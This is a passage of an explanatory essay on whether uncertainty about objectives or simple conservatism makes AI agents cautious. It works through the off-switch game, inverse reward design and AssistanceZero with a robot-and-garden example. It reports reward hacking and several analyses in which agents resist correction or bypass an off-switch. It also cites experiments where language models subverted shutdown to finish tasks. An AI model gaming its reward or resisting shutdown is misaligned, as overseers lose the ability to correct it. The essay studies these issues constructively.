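# Does uncertainty about objectives make AI agents cautious, or does plain conservatism explain it?

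## The safety benefits in dispute and a worked example

Objective uncertainty is a design proposal for safer artificial agents. Most AI systems pursue a goal that a designer fixed in advance, but an agent with objective uncertainty holds a probability distribution over what the true goal might be. Supporters expect this to make the agent cautious, since an agent that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to avoid irreversible damage and to check with people before and while it acts. Sceptics reply that much simpler devices also make an agent cautious, and they suspect that these devices produce most of the caution credited to uncertainty.

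### Agents, rewards and proxies

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which covers a thermostat as well as a household robot. A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A plan is the agent's course of action. (The technical literature prefers "policy", meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation.) One plan can lead to several outcomes, so it is usually scored by its expected reward, which is the sum of each outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply the objective and the machine looks for the plan with the highest expected reward.

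The weak point is how the agent gets its reward function. Whether a designer writes it down or a model learns it from human data, the result is a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward function that captures what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a learned proxy failed. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short stretches of play in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy that maximized the fitted reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the fitted function rewarded a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

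A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over because the reward function gives the vase no weight. Breaking a vase is the standard example of an irreversible action, meaning one that no later action can undo. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a simulated test in which an agent must get from one place to another without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state. Irreversibility matters here because an agent with the wrong reward function can often repair its mistakes once somebody corrects the function, but it cannot repair irreversible ones such as the broken vase.

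### What objective uncertainty gets credit for

Supporters claim four benefits, one of which is that the agent avoids irreversible actions. According to *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), an agent that is unsure of the reward now but will know more later should keep its ability to pursue any of the candidate rewards while still collecting what reward it can.

Asking for clarification is another disputed benefit. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware of its uncertainty about the king's reward function, he observes, could have asked "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The assistant estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its later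 decisions and weighs that against acting at once.

Supporters also claim that uncertain agents accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the best-known argument for this, using a simple model in which a robot that is uncertain about what a somewhat rational human wants has a positive incentive to let the human switch it off. The last claimed benefit is protection against loopholes in the reward function. In inverse reward design, the method of the 2017 paper, the agent treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It therefore has reason to distrust a high score in a situation the designer never considered.

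Much of this work uses the assistance game, a model in which an agent serves a human while learning the reward function, which the human already knows. According to slides from a talk by Russell, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, the robot in such a game asks questions, asks for permission, defers to the human and allows itself to be switched off. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adds that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Rohin Shah, summarizing Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the Alignment Newsletter, called the uncertainty "a feature, not a bug", but added that a robot that is very uncertain about the reward is much less able to help. The title *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the claim most boldly.

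### The rival explanation

Plain conservatism is any rule that favours familiar or low-risk actions and does not depend on the agent expecting to learn the true objective. A designer can penalise the agent for changing the environment, make it judge plans by their worst case, or keep it close to actions that people already trust. Such an agent may avoid breaking the vase even if it never changes its view of its objective.

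This explanation has considerable merit. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* itself notes that low-impact agents take fewer irreversible actions and so preserve their ability to optimize many reward functions. This is the first benefit supporters list, and the low-impact agent gets it from a penalty rather than from uncertainty about its objective.

In the inverse reward design experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed a distribution over true reward functions. They decided against maximizing expected reward because it would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", and had the robot plan for the worst case instead. So when the robot steers around lava that its designer forgot to mention, a sceptic can fairly ask whether the distribution or the worst-case rule is responsible.

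Uncertainty about objectives and conservatism probably each explain some of the caution. A worst-case rule needs candidate objectives to be pessimistic about, and the distribution provided one in which lava was bad. Conservatism also seems to explain standing still more easily than asking a question, since a penalty on change gives an agent no particular reason to seek an answer.

### Three ingredients that usually arrive together

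Part of the disagreement comes from bundling. "An agent that is uncertain about its objective" can refer to any or all of the following features:

- The agent represents several candidate reward functions and gives each a probability. Once it has taken the evidence into account, these probabilities form its posterior over rewards.
- The agent has a rule for turning many candidates into one decision. Risk-neutral planning chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidates. Pessimistic planning chooses the plan that does best when judged by the worst candidate, or the worst few.
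- The agent expects to learn more about which candidate is right, and can change its plan when it does.

A designer can adopt any one of these without the others. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a practical example. The method first infers a posterior over rewards from an expert's demonstrations. It then looks for a policy that does well on either expected return or a risk-averse criterion, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst few per cent of cases. Both versions can run on a fixed set of demonstrations. The agent requests new demonstrations only in a further step, starting from situations chosen to reduce its uncertainty or improve its performance the most.

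The combining rule is easy to mistake for a technical detail. Amodei and colleagues suggest using several reward functions as a defence against reward hacking, and they list averaging, taking the minimum and taking quantiles in a single sentence, as options to try. The expectation of learning can vary too, by degrees. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models it as the probability that the agent learns the true reward function at any given timestep.

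### The shortcut

The rest of this discussion uses a small example to keep the ingredients separate. A robot has to carry a box to its owner's shed, and the direct route crosses a patch of plants that the robot would permanently destroy. The robot can predict the destruction but not whether the owner would mind.

The shortcut is harmless and worth +10 if she has no use for the plants, but it is worth −50 if she values them. A slower detour around the patch is worth +3 either way. The robot puts the probability of harm, *p*, at 0.1.

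| Plan | Owner does not value the plants (probability 0.9) | Owner values the plants (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +10 | −50 | +4 |
| Detour | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Each of the two middle columns is a candidate reward function, so this robot fully meets the definition of objective uncertainty. Suppose it is risk-neutral and can't learn more before it acts. The shortcut has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and the detour has 3, so the robot drives over the plants. One time in ten, it destroys something its owner cares about a great deal, even though it weighted that possibility exactly as its probabilities require.

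### Why averaging removes the uncertainty

The result does not depend on the numbers. Let the candidate reward functions be $R_1, \dots, R_n$, with probabilities $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Write $\xi$ for a complete course of events and $P(\xi \mid \pi)$ for its probability when the robot follows plan $\pi$. A risk-neutral robot scores each plan under every candidate and averages the scores:

$$\sum_i b_i \sum_\xi P(\xi \mid \pi)\, R_i(\xi) \;=\; \sum_\xi P(\xi \mid \pi) \sum_i b_i R_i(\xi) \;=\; \sum_\xi P(\xi \mid \pi)\, \bar R(\xi)$$

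The two sums can change places because expected reward is linear in the reward function. The right-hand side is the expected reward of the same plan under a single reward function, $\bar R$, the mean of the candidates. A designer could have given $\bar R$ (shortcut 4, detour 3) at the start to a robot with no uncertainty about its objective, and that robot would rank every plan the same way as the uncertain one.

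The spread of the candidates does not affect the robot's choice. The robot would also take a shortcut worth +104 or −96 at even odds, because that averages 4 too. It also makes no difference that the uncertainty is about values. If the robot knew exactly what its owner cares about and were unsure only which plants grew in the patch, the same calculation would give the same answer.

The leading proponents of objective uncertainty have proved a version of this themselves. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a game with two phases. The human and the robot take turns in the learning phase, then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase and observes nothing further about the reward. Extending a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, they show that the robot's best policy in deployment maximizes the mean reward.

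In their example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. The robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. It then sees the human make two staples on her turn, which in this set-up shows that θ is below 1/3. From then on, the robot acts as though θ were exactly 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

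If the human has no turn, the mean of θ is 1/2, so 50 of each item is worth 50, while 90 of either is worth 45, and the robot makes 50 of each. A robot certain that the human likes paperclips and staples equally would do the same, so this apparent hedging does not require uncertainty about what she wants.

The mean can also differ from every objective the owner might have. No possible owner of the box-carrying robot values the shortcut at the mean of 4. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a related warning from Choi and Kim, who showed that a robot which estimates an expert's reward function by the posterior mean may adopt a policy inconsistent with the expert's behaviour.

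The supporters' case rests on one step in the proof. The probabilities $P(\xi \mid \pi)$ carry no index $i$, so what happens when the robot follows a plan must not depend on which candidate is true. An owner who answers a question or reaches for the off-switch breaks that condition, because what she does depends on what she wants. The collapse to the mean therefore holds for a robot that will learn nothing more, but the proof leaves open what a robot that can expect to learn more should do.

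For the robot without such prospects, the four benefits mostly disappear. It gains nothing from asking questions, and it will resist correction whenever resisting scores higher under its fixed mean reward. Loopholes can also survive averaging. Suppose a vacuum cleaner assigns equal probability to two candidate rewards, one that gives +1 each time it dumps and re-collects its dust and one that gives nothing for this. The mean reward is +0.5 each time, so a machine with nothing else to do keeps dumping. The robot avoids only those irreversible actions that happen to score badly under the mean reward.

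### When the mean itself turns cautious

Sometimes the mean does score them badly. If the probability of harm is *p*, the shortcut is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*, which falls below the detour's value of 3 once *p* exceeds 7/60, or about 0.117. The example deliberately uses a probability just under that threshold. At *p* = 0.12, the robot takes the detour even though it is not pessimistic and does not expect to learn more. This is real caution, and it comes from giving weight to a candidate reward function that a careless designer would have left out. But a single reward function can produce the same caution, since a robot given fixed values of 2.8 for the shortcut and 3 for the detour also takes the detour.

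That observation bears on one of the earliest proposals to use uncertainty to limit side effects. Amodei and colleagues reason that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. They suggest replacing the agent's single reward function with a prior distribution over reward functions that reflects this asymmetry, which could encourage the agent to avoid large effects on its surroundings.

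For a risk-neutral agent with nothing more to learn, the caution comes entirely from a prior that leans towards harm. If the box-moving robot's prior makes breaking the vase as likely to be good as bad, by equal amounts, the mean value of the vase is zero and the robot is as indifferent to it as before. If the prior leans towards harm, the mean value of breaking the vase is negative, so the robot goes around. In the shortcut example, a prior that makes harm more likely than not puts *p* above 0.5 and the value of the shortcut below −20, so the detour is clearly better. The prior in effect adds a penalty for disturbing things, much like the impact penalties that other researchers write directly into the reward.

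The prior may still be a sensible way to set the penalty, since it ties the size to a judgement about how often changes do harm and how much. As with any penalty on change, the change has to be measured against a baseline. Amodei and colleagues list the choice of baseline as an open challenge and suggest using a conservative but reliable policy. They do not specify how the agent should combine the candidates, or whether it can expect to find out which is true.

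Those two choices determine what the robot does at *p* = 0.1. A pessimistic robot judges each route by the candidate objective that gives it the lowest score. It compares −50 for the shortcut with +3 for the detour, and takes the detour. A robot that can easily question its owner asks whether she values the plants, and takes the shortcut if she doesn't.

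## An agent that expects to learn has its own reason to wait

A robot that asks its owner about the plants before picking a route still ranks its plans by expected reward. It waits because her answer will help it choose. Supporters of objective uncertainty base their argument on this reason for waiting.

### The case as its supporters put it

Stuart Russell summarizes the approach in three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. On this view, a human who reaches for the off-switch gives the machine evidence that it was about to do something she does not want. Since its only objective is to satisfy her preferences, it then has no motive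 to stop her.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked out much of the mathematics with Russell at Berkeley, gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her (*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). He therefore wants systems that respond to their uncertainty about the goal, and argues that this uncertainty gives them an incentive to seek supervision. If he is right, the designer need not add obedience as a separate rule.

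*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper Russell co-wrote, applies the argument to chatbots. It criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training AI assistants on people's ratings. RLHF rewards single replies that raters like, which discourages an assistant from asking a clarifying question or hedging. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on what the user really wants, so it benefits from finding out. The paper also sketches a version for language models, in which the assistant would talk over many turns with a simulated user whose task it does not know at the start, and another model would judge whether it had completed the task.

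### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* turns the argument into a small calculation. Let *U* be the utility that some action would have for the human. The robot does not know *U*, but it has a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

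Suppose the human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. A robot that waits gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. A robot that does not wait must either act or switch off, and the better of these is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so waiting is worth at least as much as not waiting.

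The size of the advantage takes one more step. Write *G* for the expected gain, E[max(*U*, 0)], and *L* for the expected loss, E[max(−*U*, 0)], so that E[*U*] = *G* − *L*. If *G* is larger than *L*, a robot on its own would act and expect *G* − *L*. Waiting is worth *G*, so the human improves matters by *L*, the losses she prevents. If *L* is larger, a robot on its own would switch itself off and get 0, and the human improves matters by *G*, the good actions she rescues. In both cases

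$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \min(G, L).$$

The advantage disappears only if the robot is sure that the action can't do harm or sure that it can't do good. The derivation doesn't assume risk aversion, since the robot just averages over the possible values of *U*. Its uncertainty can't be replaced by a mean reward because the human's choice depends on *U*.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth retells an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice approves with probability 0.6 and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range runs from −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the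 hotel, and asking is only slightly better than booking outright, at 40.5 compared with 40.

The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield some fixed fraction of the action's expected utility, and the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off. *The Off-Switch Game* compares a random press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good. The paper also shows that a robot certain about *U* is willing to wait only if the human never makes a mistake, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

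### What a question about the plants is worth

In the shortcut example, the detour takes the place of switching off. Compared with the detour's +3, the shortcut gains 7 if the owner has no use for the plants and loses 53 if she values them. The expected gain is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 53 = 5.3. A free and reliable answer would add the smaller figure, 5.3, to the robot's best expected score without asking, raising it from 4 to 9.3. If asking takes up owner time worth 1, the expected score is 8.3.

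| Plan | Owner does not value the plants (probability 0.9) | Owner values the plants (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +10 | −50 | +4 |
| Detour | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +9 | +2 | +8.3 |

Asking beats committing to either route when the probability of harm is between 1/53 (about 0.019) and 6/7 (about 0.86). At even odds, the expected value is −20 for the shortcut, 3 for the detour and 5.5 for asking. A robot that asks can spare the plants if the owner values them and take the shortcut if she doesn't. A conservative rule that always picks the detour also spares the plants, but it gives up the shortcut even when she doesn't value them. Below 1/53, however, the robot drives over the plants without asking, because it expects to lose less that way than by asking.

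The owner might also give the wrong answer. Suppose she does so with probability *e* and the robot obeys whatever it hears. A wrong answer loses 7 when the plants don't matter and 53 when they do, for an average loss of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 53 = 11.6. Asking is then worth 8.3 − 11.6*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below about 0.37.

An owner who is wrong one time in three is therefore still worth consulting, but the error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on the robot's prior. If the robot puts the probability of harm at 0.02, asking a perfectly reliable owner is worth 8.86 and acting is worth 8.8, so an error rate of even 1% is enough to make the robot act without consulting her.

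### Planning around answers that have not come yet

In the off-switch game, the robot can ask one question about one action. Assistance games extend the idea to tasks with many steps. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The robot's objective is always to serve the human, so learning that she wants coffee in the morning does not make it want coffee itself.

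When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. The same paper compares two ways of showing a robot where the rewards lie on a grid. An expert acting for her own benefit goes straight to the best spot, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A teacher takes a path that shows the robot both high-reward areas, which gives it a better estimate of the whole reward function. The paper also proves that the robot can forget the details of what it has seen and keep only its posterior over rewards. The game then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden.

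Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A reward learner gathers feedback, fits a reward function and then optimizes it. According to *AssistanceZero*, Shah and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant for a human who behaves in a given way also means solving a POMDP. The assistant plans its learning and acting together, so it can take into account the feedback it expects later when choosing what to do now.

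Suppose that in the shortcut example the owner is out for an hour, and standing idle until she returns costs 5. Waiting and then asking is worth 3.3, which is less than the 4 for driving over the plants. But the robot could spend the hour loading the box and carrying it to the point where the two routes divide, which it has to do in any case. If this removes the cost of waiting, asking is again worth 8.3. To do this, the robot has to be able to plan around her return. If it must settle its objective before it starts work, it has to either idle or guess. An agent has a similar incentive when it will learn the true objective later, whether or not it asks.

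### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* used a building game modelled on Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant helps a human build the house she has in mind on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, without seeing the plan. The reward is based on how many blocks must still be placed or removed to finish the house, so each correct move earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

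Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most attempts to place or break a block were wrong, and the assistant learned to build little or nothing. This inaction came from a noisy training signal, though an observer could easily mistake it for caution. It also didn't help the simulated human, who needed 203 building actions with this assistant and 200 without it.

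The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. With the same simulated human, the new assistant built 27% of the house and cut her actions to 158. The researchers then switched to a more realistic simulated human and compared three kinds of assistant:

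| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what the human will do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers also tested AssistanceZero with people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two blocks it had placed incorrectly, it broke the other incorrect blocks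 itself.

None of these tasks appears to have tested irreversible harm. The assistant loses a point for misplacing a block and regains it by removing the block, so guessing carries little risk. It did guess, and in one case it built walls too tall and lowered them only after the human objected. The experiment is good evidence that agents which plan under uncertainty about a goal can be useful and correctable at a much larger scale than before, but it provides little evidence about whether they would spare the plants.

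It also provides only a little evidence about the rival explanation. The prediction-trained assistant, which acts only when it is confident of the human's next move, is the closest to a conservative competitor, and it contributed almost nothing. But its whole training method differs from AssistanceZero's. A cleaner test would compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that plans in the same way but from a single best guess of the house.

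### Humans who make mistakes

The oldest objection is that people are not reliable judges of their own interests. *The Off-Switch Game* raises it with the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car's software can determine fairly well what the car should do, while the toddler has little idea, so offering the child a big red off-switch would be irresponsible.

To study milder cases, the paper models a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

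$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here *π*′(*U*) is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term against waiting is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it as often but at random. The term in favour of waiting grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track what is good for her. The robot waits only if it is uncertain enough, and her decisions are good enough, for the second term to outweigh the first.

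This kind of human protects the plants better than one who errs at a constant rate. With *β* = 5, applied to the difference between the two routes, the owner wrongly forbids a harmless shortcut about 20% of the time but almost never sacrifices plants she values. Asking is worth about 7.05. This result assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they can misjudge important questions too, especially when a machine's plan is hard to understand.

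*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the agent as weighing its confidence in its own decision against its confidence in the human's. The human knows more about what she wants, but her preferences may be inconsistent, and she may be too slow for tasks like stock trading that take milliseconds. Benavoli and colleagues object that the analysis models an irrational human as one who deliberately minimizes her own utility, and note that its agent never learns her preferences.

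Their own model is a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. The human's message is a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to form a distribution over her possible utility functions and then considers a new recipe. It can adopt the recipe, keep the existing one or let her decide. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, an uncertain robot lets her decide whenever the expected benefit is large enough, while a robot without uncertainty never does.

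Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models, such as ordinary neural networks, that provide no measure of uncertainty.

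The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because a robot without uncertainty could not have deferred under the model's rules. The theorem also covers only robots that defer when doing so maximizes expected utility. Uncertainty is necessary for deference in this model because the model leaves out every other reason. For example, a designer could require the robot to stop on command, and researchers have described pessimistic agents that ask a mentor for help.

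*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same researchers, extends the analysis. People who train AI systems often have to say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare the two. They may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot treats this inconsistency as error and has less reason to defer to them, so the paper recommends letting people decline to rank the options.

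The paper also cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. To prevent this, it proposes giving the instruction to shut down lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This ranking would work however confident the agent was about the rest of its objective.

A robot could deal with human error by learning how its particular human errs, but this can also go wrong. Hadfield-Menell studies a human who is still learning which of several options is best. She and the robot can learn as fast as possible if she uses her choices purely as coded messages to the robot, but if the robot assumes the wrong code, performance can be arbitrarily bad.

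People may also be unsure of their own values, whereas the basic off-switch game assumes that the human can tell whether *U* is positive. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. In their model, a person splits a vaguely described option into more precise ones. The robot's owner might realize that "crossing the patch" could mean crossing the weeds or crossing the roses. She does not expect reflection to raise or lower how much she values the option as a whole, but she can gain by picking the better version. This gives the robot a reason to let her think before she answers, as long as the delay does little harm.

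### Deference is not guaranteed

Neth accepts the mathematics of the off-switch game but argues that it can't support a guarantee. His simplest objection uses the earlier case in which Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Suppose Rob might misread her because the line is noisy, or she is lying or deceiving herself. Once the probability of a misleading signal passes about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. The same is true at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough.

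He also separates listening from deferring, which the off-switch game combines. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates its beliefs properly and can still choose any option afterwards. An agent that defers gives up that choice. Even with a 2% chance of a misleading signal, Rob loses no expected utility by listening to Alice, but if he deferred to her, he would book whatever she said.

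The box-carrying robot behaves the same way if it is free to ignore the answer. If the owner's error rate is below about 0.46, her objection raises the probability of harm enough that the robot takes the detour. Above that rate, the robot hears her objection and drives over the plants anyway. The value of information therefore gives stronger support to the claim that uncertain agents ask questions than to the claim that they accept correction.

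A defender can reply that a robot should overrule someone who is probably mistaken, as the car should overrule the toddler. Neth agrees, provided the robot has a sensible prior. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the right reward function, and the right prior may be just as hard to specify. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine plans to stop climate change in a way that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough in the plan and slightly doubted our signals, it would go ahead without asking.

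Neth's other objections concern the agent's reasoning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility. Some decision theories instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to know because the evidence might mislead them. If the robot asks and plans to take the shortcut on a "yes", it could lose 50 if the "yes" is false. Taking the detour without asking avoids that risk. This matters for combining the two explanations of caution, because a pessimistic rule added for safety might weaken the incentive to ask.

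Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent will at best approximate it. Neth points out that an agent which gives any probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations, though this doesn't show that such situations are common.

Neth argues that even rare failures to defer matter, because a single irreversible one could be catastrophic, and that they may not be rare, because people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. His argument refutes the guarantee that the robot will defer, but not its incentive to do so. In the original shortcut example, that incentive remains despite a great deal of human error. It fails most easily when the robot is confident, which is a problem because people most need to be able to stop a robot that is confidently wrong.

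In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that regards its objective as settled sees human oversight only as a chance that somebody will revoke its goal, so it expects to achieve more if people are less likely to intervene. An agent that is uncertain about its objective expects to achieve more if people are more likely to intervene, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough.

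Clark's definition of "settled" also requires the agent to be sure of its own competence, so an agent that knows its goal but doubts its ability to carry it out can value oversight too. *The Off-Switch Game* adds in a footnote that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still choose disastrously if it lacked some fact that she had. In these models, the robot defers because the human knows something useful that it does not. Her preferences are an important example, but a robot unsure only about which plants grow in the patch would have the same reason to ask her.

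### Costly questions and other sources

Questions also take up people's time. Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message and find that a robot without uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. An uncertain robot defers if the information is worth the penalty. In the shortcut example with a reliable owner, the robot accepts any penalty up to 5.3. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want a working off-switch not to penalise the machine for communicating with them.

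Designers can strengthen a robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the extra uncertainty eventually makes it less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* shows this with a robot that gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior, and the loss from extra uncertainty is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

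The robot may also have sources of information other than the human. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its result depends on the human's decision being the only evidence about the objective. With another source available, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose the box-carrying robot can read the owner's garden diary, which reliably records which plants she values, and that doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. Reading the diary is worth 8.8, compared with 8.3 for asking her. The plants are just as safe, but the robot no longer has a reason to consult their owner. An agent that has learned everything it can about its objective loses this reason to defer altogether.

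## Risk-averse planning over a set of possible rewards

A robot that judges each plan by its worst case takes the detour even if the owner will never return to answer a question. Supporters of objective uncertainty often cite Inverse Reward Design, and its robot planned for the worst case, so it is the obvious place to check whether this decision rule or the uncertainty causes the caution.

### The proxy as evidence

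The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the designer has a particular environment in mind when she writes a proxy reward. The better a proxy would make the robot behave in that environment, judged by what she truly wants, the more likely she is to choose it. If she was thinking of grass and dirt, her proxy is good evidence about how she values those but no evidence about how she values lava.

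The reward functions are linear. A list of features *φ*(*ξ*) records what happens along a route *ξ*, such as how many grass cells it crosses, and a list of weights *w* gives each feature a value. Write *w*\* for the true weights, $\tilde w$ for the ones the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The likelihood of her proxy is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

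where $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features along the routes the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed her proxy. The number *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. At *β* = 0 her proxy is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over every proxy she might have written. Without it, a candidate that scores all behaviour highly would look likely for that reason alone. Computing it exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the researchers approximate it. They either sample a limited number of proxies or pretend that the robot has watched *β* expert demonstrations of the behaviour its proxy produces.

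In the shed example, what the robot can infer from its reward function depends on the training environment the owner had in mind. Suppose she writes the reward function herself and chooses a proxy that ignores plants over one that protects them. If she was thinking of gardens without plants, both proxies would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot learns nothing from her choice and the probability that she values the plants stays at 0.1. If she was thinking of this garden, the proxy she chose would have sent the robot over the patch. With *β* = 0.1, an owner who values the plants makes that choice about 0.5% of the time and an owner who doesn't value them makes it about 67% of the time, so the probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.0008.

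The robot still has to choose a route. It draws weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ from the posterior and looks for the route that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

A designer can make the robot more pessimistic by drawing more samples, without changing what it believes. A candidate with probability 0.1, for example, has a 65% chance of appearing among ten draws and a 99.5% chance among fifty.

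### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two simple conditions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. One condition added lava that the designer had not foreseen. The other imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed on every training cell. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for that lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treats reward functions that rely on either sensor as equally likely, and the worst-case planner sends it to a cell that both sensors read as a target.

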